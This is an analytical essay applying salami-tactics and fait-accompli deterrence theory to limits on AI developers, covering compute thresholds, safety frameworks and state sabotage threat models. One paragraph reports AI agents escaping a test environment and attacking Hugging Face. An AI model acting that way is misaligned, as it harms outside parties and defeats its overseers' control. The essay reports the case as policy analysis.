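# Threshold creep in AI development: how many small steps wear down a limit

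## What is threshold creep, and who sets limits on AI developers?

Threshold creep is the gradual loss of a limit through steps that are each too small to provoke the response meant to protect it. Someone goes slightly past the point where people stopped last time, nothing happens, and everyone measures the next step from the new point. Strategists have studied the pattern mostly in territorial disputes, where one government encroaches on another's position. It also matters for artificial intelligence, where states, regulators and companies have proposed or adopted limits on what developers may build and on what they must do before releasing it. Many developers now work close to those limits at once.

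### Deterrence and the ways around it

A limit of this sort usually depends on deterrence, which means keeping someone from acting by making them fear the consequences. The American economist Thomas Schelling, whose writing on nuclear strategy still supplies much of the vocabulary, uses this dictionary definition in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966). His everyday example is a pedestrian who deters trucks by walking against the light on a busy street. The pedestrian would be hurt far worse in a collision, but the driver still wants to avoid one. The deterrer is whoever threatens the consequences, whether a rival state, a regulator or a group of firms.

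The threshold, or red line, is the point beyond which the threatened response should follow. A deterrer may state it or leave it understood, and the stated line often differs from the real one. Schelling observes that no government is likely to start a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border. The commitment does not apply below some level of trespass, and usually nobody can say exactly what that level is.

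Challengers exploit that vagueness with probes. A probe is a small, deniable step, such as stopping a convoy or flying over a border, taken to learn how the deterrer will respond. If the deterrer objects, the challenger calls the step an accident and has lost nothing. If the deterrer doesn't object, the challenger repeats the step on a larger scale and starts to treat it as a right.

A fait accompli is a change made without the other side's consent, which the other side must then accept or try to reverse. The usual example is Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*, by the US Army officer Brandon Colas (2022), reports that Ukraine lost 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and nearly all of its navy, with a single Ukrainian casualty. The move is strong because it leaves the other side to act next. After Russia had risked a war to take Crimea, Ukraine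 had to risk one to get it back. Schelling called this kind of task compellence, which means making an adversary do something, and he thought it harder than keeping an adversary from starting. A demand to go back, unlike a demand to stop, raises the questions of how far and by when. A fait accompli can also be large. Egypt's president Nasser nationalized the Suez Canal in 1956 in a single act, which the defense journal War on the Rocks describes as neither gradual nor coercive.

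Salami tactics are repeated small gains, each too small to provoke serious retaliation. Schelling's example is a child who is told not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, since no more of him is in the water than before. He wades about without going deeper, then goes a little deeper, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. No step was much worse than what they had just allowed. *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) defines the term more strictly, as the repeated use of limited faits accomplis within a lasting rivalry, and models when a rival will tolerate one.

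The name "salami tactics" comes from Hungary. In the election of November 1945 the Communists won 17 percent of the vote and the Smallholders' Party won 56 percent, but by the middle of 1948 the Communists were in control. Their leader, Mátyás Rákosi, explained how in an address to party trainees, published in English as *How we took over Hungary* (1952). Before each demand the party gauged the likely reaction, and where it could it started with a modest one so that its opponents had no reason to mobilize. It asked first for state control of the banks and only later for nationalization of the largest. It nationalized industry in four or five phases over several years, beginning with the mines.

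Rákosi himself used the phrase more narrowly, for pressing the Smallholders to expel their own members a few at a time. In March 1946, after a demonstration by more than 40,000 workers in Budapest, the Smallholders expelled 21 of their deputies, and more expulsions followed. "This work we called 'Salami Tactics'", he said. TIME magazine brought the phrase to American readers that spring and conflated this meaning with demanding a little more each day, "thin slice after thin slice", which is the sense that stuck.

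His account needs some caution, because Rákosi was boasting about his own victory several years after the fact, and the historian Norman Stone has suggested that an opponent, Zoltán Pfeiffer, coined the term. The metaphor also leaves out that Rákosi did not take the state security police slice by slice. His party held it from the first day, and Soviet troops were in the country throughout. Even if the Smallholders had spotted the pattern early, they would have had little to retaliate with.

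### Training runs, releases and open weights

The AI models discussed here are very large collections of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Developers set these numbers in a training run, in which thousands of specialized chips pass huge quantities of text and other data through the model over weeks or months and adjust the weights little by little to improve its predictions.

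The size of a training run is usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. SB 53, California's main law on advanced AI, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, according to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A computer doing a trillion operations a second would need about three million years to do that many. The total includes fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model to change or improve its behavior. Fine-tuning generally costs far less than the original run, so a firm with a modest budget can start from another developer's model.

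The size of a training run is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do, so developers also test the model, for example to see whether it can find and exploit flaws in software. They compare the results with a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which some safeguard is required. OpenAI's rules include a level called "High" for cybersecurity. According to Brittney Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the Midas Project, a watchdog group, the first model OpenAI placed at that level was a coding model released in February 2026.

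Release means making the model available to others. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access can still add safeguards, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. If it instead publishes the weights, anyone can download the open-weight model, run it privately and fine-tune it, including to remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Publishing the weights is a clear fait accompli, because a deterrer can punish the developer afterwards but cannot restore the earlier situation.

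A marginal step is a training run, release or rule change that adds little to what already exists. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "little", since that depends on what the step is compared with.

### Who can punish whom

The most serious threats are those that states can make against each other. In March 2025, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to strike first. The regime is meant to deter any state from seeking dominance through AI, especially through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that if the state loses control of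 the system, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, everyone else is at its mercy. Rivals would therefore rather wreck the project than let it finish.

The threats form a ladder:

- espionage against a developer's staff and facilities;
- covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with training data or quietly degrade a run, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium enrichment;
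- open cyberattacks on a datacenter's cooling or power supply;
- physical attacks on the datacenter itself;
- wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this regime already exists by default, because sabotage is fairly easy and burying a datacenter out of reach would take years and be very expensive. They are probably right that states could sabotage a rival's project, but states may not be willing to. Bombing a datacenter risks war, and it is hard to imagine a state doing so over a training run slightly larger than the last. The limit is also vague. The proposal separates "destabilizing" projects from acceptable ones such as consumer services, and critics dispute whether rivals could tell when a project had become destabilizing.

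Governments can use their power more easily over firms within their reach, since they can fine, sue and issue orders without risking a war. SB 53 uses only some of that power. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they identify potentially catastrophic capabilities and what they do about them. They must also report serious safety incidents. The law does not limit how capable a model can be or ban any model.

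The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Amendments lowered the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts the cap with an earlier bill that tied penalties to the cost of computing, up to 10 percent for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. If the computing for a model cost $500 million, that formula would have allowed a first fine of $50 million. Gallagher thinks the cap deters very little and compares it with Anthropic's revenue, which was nearing a rate of $20 billion a year in early 2026, or roughly $1 million every half hour.

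A state can do more than impose fines under SB 53. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which AI agents (programs that act with little human direction) got out of the company's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Xinhua reports that the state wants $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant, along with restitution, the surrender of related profits and binding court orders. The orders could matter most, because a judge might dictate how OpenAI runs its tests. But this suit followed an intrusion into another company's systems that lasted about two and a half days, and small steps seldom cause the kind of harm to a victim that a state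 could sue over.

Firms also set limits on themselves through safety frameworks, which are published rules on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each have one, and at a 2024 summit in Seoul the major American companies promised governments that they would keep to theirs. Under Anthropic's original version, if a model reached a given capability, the company would add a given safeguard or pause.

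The power to punish is weakest when an AI developer sets its own limits, because the same firm writes the rule, runs the test and judges the result. Its reasons to keep its promise are its reputation, the opinion of staff and customers, and perhaps the fear that rivals will respond to its lapse with lapses of their own. A firm can also rewrite the promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have given developers' safety frameworks some legal force. But California's law requires a firm to follow whatever framework it chose to write. A developer that weakens its framework meets the law's requirements for changing it by publishing the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

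### The field in late 2026

The strongest publicly available models in December 2026 come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which also have stronger models they have not released. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. A much larger group of firms adapts models built by others. A threat that worries one of these groups may not matter to another. For example, California can take OpenAI to court, but it has very little power over a model that is already on other people's computers.

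Whether a limit can last in a field like this depends on whether a deterrer must punish marginal steps to hold a threshold, and on whether a crowd differs from a single challenger. Punishing every small step would take more effort than any single step seems to justify, and the threat to do so sounds like a bluff. But letting them all pass may move the threshold until there is nothing left to defend. Rákosi had a plan, and Maass's definition assumes the same rivals facing each other over time. Developers who each add a little may have no common plan and no wish to wear down a limit, but together they can still do so, through what might be called collective erosion. Punishing one of them might not stop the rest.

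## Why does a deterrer let a small step pass?

A deterrer usually lets a small step pass because responding would do it more harm than the step does. Each such decision can be sensible, and people make similar ones in private life. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling points out that even people who guard their rights jealously will settle out of court or overlook a minor offense, because lawsuits are expensive.

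Vague commitments make it even easier to let a small step pass. Some governments are vague on purpose. In the 1950s the United States announced that it might or might not respond to an attack on Quemoy, a small island where the Chinese Nationalists had stationed many of their best troops, depending on whether the attack looked like part of an assault on Formosa (now Taiwan). More often a government would like to be precise but can't, because nobody can list in advance every kind of violation and the response it deserves.

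Steady erosion also needs a smooth scale from trivial to serious. If a sharp break separates minor trespasses from major ones, the deterrer can ignore everything below the break and respond to whatever crosses it. If severity rises smoothly, the challenger can start below the level that would provoke anyone and go up by amounts too small to notice. Schelling writes that violations of a truce grow larger and larger, and "the day never comes when the camel's back breaks under a ..." A landlord can force a tenant out in the same way by turning off the water and electricity, since no single day without them calls for a violent response. The amount of computing in a training run is also a smooth scale, and a run slightly above California's line is hardly different from one slightly below it.

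The tactic doesn't always work. Schelling thought the Soviet Union had used it in Cuba for a long time, apparently unaware that American patience had a limit. He also thought the Korean War may have begun as a low-level incident that its planners hoped would stay below the American threshold. A vague commitment encourages probes but also leaves the challenger unsure how much it can get away with. A deterrer that can't enforce every detail may therefore benefit from a reputation for occasionally overreacting.

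Schelling describes how erosion happens but doesn't work out exactly when a deterrer should tolerate it. The political scientist Richard Maass tries to do so in *Salami Tactics* with a small model from game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others will do.

### When it makes sense to accept the loss

The model has two moves. The challenger decides whether to take a step. If it does, the deterrer decides whether to accept the result or retaliate with war, sanctions or some other penalty.

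Call the deterrer's loss from this step i, and the further losses it expects if the step stands x. By accepting, it loses i + x. Retaliating costs it r and has some chance, v, of reversing the step and heading off the further losses. If the attempt fails, the deterrer loses i + x anyway, on top of what it spent. Retaliating therefore costs r + (1 − v)(i + x) on average. The deterrer should accept the step when that is more than i + x, which simplifies to

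r > v(i + x)

A deterrer lets a small step pass when retaliating would do the deterrer more harm than it can expect to prevent. Accepting the step is then the better choice, even for a deterrer that resents the step and would never have agreed to it.

A tiny step can be worth resisting if enough is likely to follow. But if v is zero, the right-hand side is zero, and the deterrer does best to accept any step, however large. Published model weights are close to this case, since no retaliation can undo the release. The size of r matters just as much. For a state thinking of bombing a rival's datacenter, r includes the risk of a war.

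President Truman had a much easier case in June 1945. French troops had occupied a province in northern Italy, which France meant to annex as a "minor frontier adjustment", and said they would treat any effort to dislodge them as a hostile act. Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left. The French depended completely on those supplies, and Schelling reports that the message worked. Truman gave up very little by withholding supplies and was very likely to succeed, so even a modest loss was worth reversing.

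The challenger makes its own calculation first. Suppose the step costs it c, and it expects later gains of y if the step succeeds. It thinks the deterrer will accept with probability p, and that retaliation would hurt it by an amount u. Maass concludes that it should go ahead when

(1 − v(1 − p))(i + y) > c + (1 − p)u

The first bracket is the chance that the challenger keeps its gain. The challenger loses the gain only if the deterrer retaliates (probability 1 − p) and the retaliation works (probability v). The right-hand side is the cost of the step plus the expected punishment. If the challenger is sure the deterrer won't retaliate, its present and future gains need only exceed the cost of the step (i + y > c).

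The challenger takes the step and the deterrer accepts it only if both conditions hold. Maass combines them into r > v(c + x − y), which is necessary but not sufficient for success. The variable i drops out, leaving the costs, the chance of reversal, and the gap between the losses the deterrer fears and the gains the challenger expects. Earlier models mostly assumed that the two sides saw the future in the same way. Maass lets their expectations differ, and salami tactics are most attractive when the challenger expects large future gains and the deterrer expects small future losses.

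Five conditions favor the tactic:

- retaliation is expensive for the deterrer;
- retaliation is unlikely to reverse the step;
- the step is cheap to take;
- the deterrer doesn't expect much more to follow;
- the challenger does.

Challengers can improve most of these conditions. They can threaten to hit back, and they can change things so quickly and thoroughly that the earlier situation can't be restored. They can let sympathetic private groups do the work, which takes few resources and is deniable. They can calm the deterrer's fears by giving a respectable reason for the step, as Hitler did when he justified annexing Austria by national self-determination. Even a failed attempt may teach them what the deterrer cares about.

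The last two conditions are hard to meet together, though. A challenger with large ambitions wants to take many steps, but every step makes those ambitions harder to hide. Maass warns that frequent and brazen steps can convince the other side that the challenger is worth stopping even at a large sacrifice.

### Ten slices

In an invented example, a deterrer loses 4 units of value by retaliating, and retaliation has an even chance of success, so r = 4 and v = 0.5. The challenger wants something worth 10 units and can take it all at once or in ten slices worth 1 each.

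If the challenger takes everything at once, retaliating saves the deterrer 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average and loses it 4, so the deterrer should resist. The same calculation applies to the first slice if the deterrer foresees the other nine. But a deterrer that expects only three more slices thinks it has 4 at stake. By its estimate, retaliating would save it 2 and lose it 4, so it accepts. It accepts because it underestimates how many slices will follow, not because the challenger has made retaliation harder or more damaging.

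Now let the deterrer foresee everything but respond late:

| Slice | Left to lose | Average saving from resisting | Cost of resisting | Worth resisting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| 2 | 9 | 4.5 | 4 | Yes |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 | Break-even |
| 4 | 7 | 3.5 | 4 | No |
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | No |

In this model, resisting is worthwhile only for a short time early on. From the third slice on, the deterrer gains nothing by resisting, even though it knows it will lose the rest. Its earlier losses don't change this, because retaliation recovers only the latest slice and prevents later ones.

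The deterrer also knows least at the first slice. Suppose it isn't sure whether the challenger will stop after the current slice or go on to take everything. At the first slice, resisting is worthwhile only if the deterrer thinks the chance of a full campaign is above 7/9, or about 78 percent. A deterrer that puts the chance at three in four should still let the slice go. At the second slice the threshold rises to 7/8, or about 88 percent. At the third, resisting isn't worthwhile even if the deterrer is certain of a full campaign. The deterrer learns more about the challenger with every slice, but it also needs to be surer, because there is less left to save. In the model, slicing works because the deterrer can't tell what will follow until it is too late for that knowledge to be useful.

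If the challenger cuts the same prize into a hundred pieces, the total at stake doesn't change. The deterrer should still resist only while it has more than 8 left to lose, which now means the first twenty pieces. It has more occasions to respond, but each loss looks a tenth as important.

Making retaliation less harmful to the deterrer helps a good deal more. If the deterrer lost 2 instead of 4 by retaliating, resisting would be worthwhile through the sixth slice. If it lost 0.4, resisting each slice would be worthwhile on its own, and the deterrer wouldn't have to predict anything. Maass advises governments to develop a range of penalties that do less harm to the government imposing them, since few people believe a threat of war over something minor.

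Punishment has to be fairly heavy to deter an ambitious challenger. Suppose a challenger loses 0.5 by taking each slice and is certain of retaliation that would hurt it by 3. If it wants only one slice, its average gain is 0.5 and its loss is 3.5, so it doesn't act. If it plans to take all ten, its average gain is 5 for the same loss, so it goes ahead. The penalty therefore fails against the challenger the deterrer should worry about most.

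### What the model leaves out

The model covers one decision at a time. It reduces everything that might happen later to a single number for each side, so the deterrer can't accept this slice, watch for another and then act. Real deterrers do this constantly, and it is often reasonable. In the ten-slice example, though, resisting at the first slice leaves the deterrer better off by 1 on average and resisting at the second by only 0.5, so waiting for one more piece of evidence halves the benefit. Even the best-timed response in this example brings a small benefit and has only an even chance of working, so a deterrer might reasonably decide that a fight isn't worth it.

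A more serious gap in the model is that retaliation helps the deterrer only if it reverses the step. Punishment hurts the challenger but doesn't make it any less likely to take another slice. That seems wrong for most punishment, which people use largely to discourage a repeat. Suppose instead that retaliation scares the challenger out of taking any more slices, even when it fails to win back the current one. At the third slice, the deterrer would then lose 4.5 on average by resisting (4 from retaliating, plus an even chance of losing that slice) and 8 by accepting. Resisting would be worthwhile through the sixth slice instead of the second. The model probably makes accepting look better than it is, at least against a challenger that punishment can frighten.

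Maass's model also has only one challenger. When many developers are taking steps, a deterrer has to consider whether punishing one will restrain the others, and the model doesn't include that effect.

The model also takes the deterrer's beliefs as given. It doesn't explain how the deterrer formed its estimate of what will follow, or how it should revise that estimate after each slice. Every quantity in the model, including the deterrer's fear of further losses, is the challenger's own assessment. A challenger that guesses wrong may meet a response it didn't expect, which is roughly what Schelling thought happened in Cuba.

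Finally, Maass assumes that both sides see influence as zero-sum, so whatever the challenger gains, the deterrer loses. This assumption fits two rivals contesting land better than it fits AI, because a new model may be useful to the same people it puts at risk, and a regulator may welcome some of the steps it is supposed to limit.

### Do people get used to gradual change?

The deterrer in Maass's model sees each step clearly and can be wrong only about what comes next. Psychologists have suggested that people may instead judge each step against the last one they accepted, and so fail to notice how far things have moved. The best-known evidence comes from four experiments in Gino and Bazerman's *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009). Bazerman no longer stands by the paper, but its design clearly shows what such an effect would look like.

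In the first experiment, 76 people, mostly students, looked at photographs of a jar of pennies. Each photograph came with an estimate of how much money was in the jar, which the participant could approve or reject. Approving meant signing a statement that they honestly believed the estimate was within 10 percent of the truth. Participants earned 4 percent of every estimate they approved. The computer checked one time in ten, and a participant who had approved an estimate more than 10 percent off paid a $5 penalty. Approving a false estimate of $14 therefore earned 56 cents and risked an average penalty of 50 cents, which gave participants a slight financial incentive to approve it.

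The jar always held about $10. Half the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, and then the estimates jumped to about $14. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 at the same point. Both groups saw identical estimates for the last six rounds. Gino and Bazerman reported that the gradual group approved 52 percent of these inflated estimates, against 24 percent for the sudden-jump group. The gap was widest in the second round at $14, when 61 percent of the gradual group approved the estimate and 24 percent of the other group did. By the last round, though, 37 percent of the sudden-jump group approved it too.

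The other three experiments tested explanations for the gap. In one, participants switched to making their own estimates and were paid for accuracy. Those who had seen the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, and the others guessed $10.23, so the gradual group seemed to have partly come to believe the inflated numbers. In another, Gino and Bazerman took away the payment for approving. Approval fell to 31 percent in the gradual group and 16 percent in the abrupt group, compared with 56 and 32 percent among people who were still paid to approve. In the last, participants earned $1 for each correct judgment, which gave them a reason to catch false estimates. The gradual group still approved 19 percent of the false estimates, compared with 3 percent in the abrupt group.

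These results are probably unreliable, though they would matter a great deal to regulators and auditors if they held up. Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's collaborators report who handled the data in their joint papers, records that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments and that Bazerman never had the raw data. In a February 2025 message there, Bazerman says that he took part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, that it did not confirm the original results, and that he has "lost faith in the paper's claims".

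*Data Falsificada #5* (2026), by the researchers behind the blog Data Colada (writing as Joe Leif Uri), recounts how they published evidence of fraud in four other papers Gino had co-written. Journals retracted all four, and Harvard fired her after an investigation found direct evidence of data tampering. The post also presents evidence of fraud in a fifth paper, from 2011. The penny-jar paper is not among the five, but a replication of it failed and a co-author has disowned it, so its percentages shouldn't count as evidence that gradual change makes people less watchful.

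The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes four experiments in which David Welsh and colleagues found that getting away with minor infractions made it easier for people to justify larger ones. The experiments studied people's own conduct, so they may help explain why a challenger keeps going, but they don't show whether a deterrer stops noticing small steps.

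Some findings suggest instead that a trespass makes observers more suspicious. Anderson, Ruisch and Pizarro, in *On the Highway to Hell*, found that observers expect someone who has committed an immoral act to behave worse in the future than in the past. Merely attempting the act did not produce this expectation. In the model's terms, one clear trespass raises x. Maass lists several reasons why leaders tend to overestimate a rival's ambitions, including a habit of attributing unwelcome actions to hostile intent. A regulator may be much less suspicious of companies it doesn't regard as enemies.

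A limit can erode even when the deterrer notices every step. By the third slice in the example, a deterrer that has seen everything and expects the worst still gains nothing by resisting. Better monitoring would help only if it gave warning during the first two slices.

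## How often have states gained ground by small faits accomplis?

Over the past century, states have gained territory by small faits accomplis far more often than by threats. Most of the evidence comes from the political scientist Dan Altman, who has collected cases since 1918 of one state trying to take another's land. His work shows which targets the states seeking land chose and, for some kinds of target, how often a seizure led to war.

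### How Altman sorts the cases

In the lecture slides *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence in the 21st Century?*, Altman (2018) explains his categories with the example of an armed robber who meets a rich man holding a wallet. The robber can shoot the man and take the wallet (brute force), threaten to shoot unless the man hands it over (coercion), or grab it and bet that the man won't attack him to get it back (a fait accompli). A robber who grabs the wallet doesn't have to convince anyone beforehand that he would shoot, though a reputation for violence will help him keep it.

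Nobody can observe a government's bets directly, so Altman uses a stand-in for each strategy. An attempt to conquer an entire state counts as brute force, as when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. A transfer of land under threat counts as coercion, as when Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland in 1938. An attempt to seize only part of a state, which Altman calls a land grab, counts as a fait accompli. His example is Russia's seizure of Crimea.

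"Small" here means less than the whole country. Crimea is larger than Kuwait, but it counts as a limited gain because Ukraine survived its loss. The rule is easy to apply, but it must misclassify some cases. If a government seized a border province and fully expected to fight for it, the rule would still count the seizure as an attempted fait accompli.

### What the counts show

Maass reads Altman's figures as showing that states have gained territory by fait accompli about nine times as often as by threat since the First World War. Colas, who also draws on Altman, counts 65 land grabs after 1945 and only four attempts to absorb another state by force, including North Vietnam's successful conquest of the South and Iraq's failed conquest of Kuwait.

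The nine-to-one ratio compares gains, so it doesn't mean that a land grab is nine times as likely to succeed as a threat. States may try land grabs more often. Coercion is also easier to miss, since a government that gives in to a private threat has good reason to call the result a negotiated settlement. But even if the true ratio were half as large, a state that waited for an explicit demand before responding would still miss most of the attempts that matter.

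In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, Altman (2020) finds that attempts to conquer whole states became rare after 1945, but attempts to conquer parts of them remained far more common than earlier scholars had recognized. Those scholars had concluded that conquest fell sharply after 1945 and almost stopped after 1975, and they credited a norm against changing borders by force. Before 1945 a challenger often started a war and then occupied a large territory, while more recent challengers have tended to seize a small region and then try to avoid a war.

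Altman's book *Taking Territory* extends the record to 2024, counting 175 conquest attempts since 1918. Large conquests have declined while small seizures have persisted, according to *Dan Altman: Taking Territory* (2026), a summary from Dartmouth College's Dickey Center, where Altman was once a postdoctoral fellow.

This fits poorly with a simple theory of threshold creep. If each tolerated seizure weakened the limit on conquest, large conquests should have become more common as the small ones piled up, but they became rarer. Small violations can apparently continue for decades while the limit still holds against large ones. Altman concludes that states seem to observe a limit on aggression likely to cause a war, not on changing borders. The totals also count each seizure separately, so they can't show how often a challenger seized territory from the same victim more than once.

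### How often a seizure leads to war

Altman's clearest figures on escalation are for islands. By 2018 he had counted 36 island seizures since 1918, or 28 excluding repeats. Only one led to war, when Argentina took the Falklands in 1982 and Britain fought to get them back. No outside country fired a shot to defend the victim of any of these seizures.

One war in 36 attempts is a rate of about 3 percent, but islands are probably among the safest things to seize. Many have few or no inhabitants, and a navy can take one without meeting anybody. Land grabs in general are riskier. Miscalculated faits accomplis started many of the wars since 1945, according to the Dickey Center's summary. Altman notes in his slides that nuclear powers had by then fought each other twice, both times over small pieces of disputed ground. China and the Soviet Union fought over a river island in 1969, and India and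 Pakistan fought over the Kargil heights in Kashmir in 1999.

Challengers increasingly pick places with few people and no garrison, where they expect little trouble. Colas reports that most seizures after 1990 were of land without a garrison. This may be because troops on the spot make a war more likely, or because governments station troops on the land they care about most. Only the first explanation suggests that putting troops on an empty island would protect it. Colas also reports that a vigorous military response during a seizure is often enough to make it fail.

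The land often seems hardly worth the risk of seizing it. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that its material or ethnic value can't explain most escalations since 1945. States more often seize territory "to be seen seizing it", and Altman and Lee suspect that military officers' career incentives are often the cause. A deterrer that estimates a challenger's ambition from the value of the land may therefore badly misjudge it.

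### Gray areas

In his doctoral thesis, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, Altman (2015) found that two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 targeted a geographic gray area, either an ambiguous border or an island lying awkwardly between two countries' main territories. Seizures in such places were more likely to gain ground without starting a war, and he argues that this is why they happened more often.

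Altman describes a crisis as a contest in which the challenger looks for ways to advance without attacking. A clear border makes that difficult, because anyone who crosses it with soldiers has plainly invaded. If the maps disagree, the challenger can say that it is occupying its own land. Even if nobody believes this, it reduces the pressure to respond. The victim's allies have an excuse to stay out, the victim's public may not feel attacked, and the victim can let the matter go without implying that it would give up land beyond the disputed strip.

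In the Berlin blockade of 1948–49, one of Altman's two case studies, both sides used this tactic. Soviet forces closed the land routes to the western half of the city without firing on anyone. The Western powers responded by flying in supplies, which Moscow could have stopped only by shooting down unarmed planes.

The two-thirds figure is imperfect evidence, though, because ambiguous borders give governments something to dispute as well as making seizures safer. Some of those land grabs may have happened in gray areas simply because that is where the disputes were.

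### Florida, a slice at a time

Maass's main historical case follows one challenger through a series of steps. In the early 1800s the United States wanted Florida, then Spanish, largely because Spain controlled the mouths of rivers that carried American exports. President Jefferson tried to buy it in 1802 and was offered Louisiana instead.

In 1810 President Madison sent an agent, William Wykoff, to tell people in West Florida that the United States would welcome them if they broke with Spain. That September rebels seized the Spanish fort at Baton Rouge, and a month later Madison annexed the district, citing a crisis that had upset Spanish rule there. In March 1812 another American agent, George Mathews, led 70 Georgians and nine Floridians, who called themselves "Patriots", in seizing the border town of Fernandina and Amelia Island. When Britain protested, Madison disavowed Mathews but told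 Georgia's governor not to make the Patriots hand the land back. Mobile surrendered to the Americans without a fight in April 1813.

The next large step came in 1818, when General Andrew Jackson entered Florida with more than 1,000 men, under orders to fight the Seminoles, and took every remaining Spanish fort except St. Augustine. President Monroe rebuked him strongly enough to convince the Spanish negotiator, Luis de Onís, that Jackson had acted on his own. Monroe's secretary of state, John Quincy Adams, still used the seizures as leverage, warning Onís that Spain might soon have no part of Florida left to cede.

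Spain ceded the territory in 1819. In return, the United States took on up to $5 million in private claims against Spain and accepted a fixed border with Spanish Mexico, the concession Spain most wanted. Six years later Adams, by then president, told his envoy in Mexico to raise the idea of moving that border.

*Salami Tactics* treats this as a textbook case, and the deniable agents and respectable excuses fit Maass's model well. But Spain was desperate throughout this period. It was fighting a civil war until 1813 and then rebellions across its empire, and in 1818 the European powers agreed not to give it military aid. West Florida's own governor had offered in 1810 to hand the territory over if help didn't arrive. Spain would probably have lost Florida to one large invasion too. Taking it in small steps may have mattered more in Washington, where the Senate narrowly refused to authorize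 taking all of Florida during the War of 1812 but did authorize taking Mobile.

Some of the people who wore down Spanish rule weren't working for the United States. In 1817 adventurers under a Scot, Gregor MacGregor, seized Amelia Island and declared a republic. After they left, insurgents under a French corsair took it in the name of independent Mexico. Monroe, who hadn't planned either seizure, sent troops to clear out the insurgents and then took advantage of the disorder by citing it as proof that Spanish authority had ended.

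Maass's second case ended differently. In 2008 Russia detached Abkhazia and South Ossetia from Georgia in a five-day war. The United States responded with little more than humanitarian aid and a flight home for a Georgian brigade serving in Iraq. Afterwards the occupying forces periodically moved the border fences outward at night. In 2014 Russia took Crimea and stirred up a separatist war in eastern Ukraine, and this time the United States and Europe imposed sanctions. The sanctions didn't return Crimea to Ukraine, but Russia's prime minister estimated that they had cost his country more than $100 billion by the end of 2015.

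Maass published his article in 2021. The following February, Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the kind of war that salami tactics are supposed to avoid. The weak response to Russia's actions in 2008 may have led to those in 2014, and the limited response in 2014 may have led to the 2022 invasion, but one sequence of events can't show what firmer responses would have done. Maass chose both cases because they fit his model closely, so they illustrate how the tactic works but are weak evidence of how often it succeeds.

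### What carries over to AI

Of Altman's findings, those about how challengers choose their targets probably apply best to AI. A developer that wants to avoid trouble has reason to prefer steps that no rule clearly covers, much as a government might look for an island with no garrison. AI development offers many such steps because its limits are new and loosely worded. Like a state that seizes land, a developer can also act without threatening anyone first.

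The escalation rates carry over to AI much less well. Only one state can hold a piece of land at a time, so a seizure has an obvious victim with a strong reason to respond. Ukraine knew what it had lost in 2014 and who had taken it. When a developer trains a model that is good at breaking into computers, its rivals still have their own models, and the people at risk may never learn of the danger. A regulator that objects is acting mainly on behalf of others, much like an outside country when somebody seizes a neighbor's island, which is not encouraging, judging by the island cases. A rival state that feared for its own survival would be more like the victim.

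Capabilities can also be copied. Britain regained the Falklands once Argentina's troops surrendered, and no other country held them. But a deterrer that forces one developer to withdraw a model hasn't removed the capability if other companies can offer it.

Land grabs are also fairly easy to see. Satellite photographs can show soldiers on an island, although Maass notes that faits accomplis such as the seizure of Crimea can still catch governments off guard. A training run is harder to see because it takes place inside a building, and even the developer doesn't know exactly what the model can do until people have tested it. If many land grabs fail because of a prompt response, a deterrer in AI would need to act during training or before release, when it usually knows least. The release of an open-weight model is easy to see, but it can't be reversed.

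The historical record also omits seizures that governments considered and then abandoned. Suppose 100 governments consider seizing a piece of land, 80 give up because they fear the response, and 18 of the remaining 20 succeed. A historian would find a success rate of 90 percent and might conclude that deterrence hardly works, even though it stopped 80 of the 100. This selection must affect Altman's cases to some extent, though nobody knows how strongly.

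The same problem affects any count of AI developers' steps. Outsiders see the models companies released, and companies mostly release what they expect to get away with. If a company shelved a model because it feared a lawsuit, or trained a smaller one to stay below a legal threshold, it may never have told anyone. A long list of releases that nobody punished would therefore not prove that the limits had no effect. Determining whether they did would take evidence from inside the companies, such as records of training runs and releases they planned and then dropped.

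## What counts as a small step in AI development?

Apart from changes to the rules themselves, six kinds of small step matter most. In each, a developer makes AI slightly more capable or slightly easier to obtain. The steps differ in who can see them and whether anyone can undo them.

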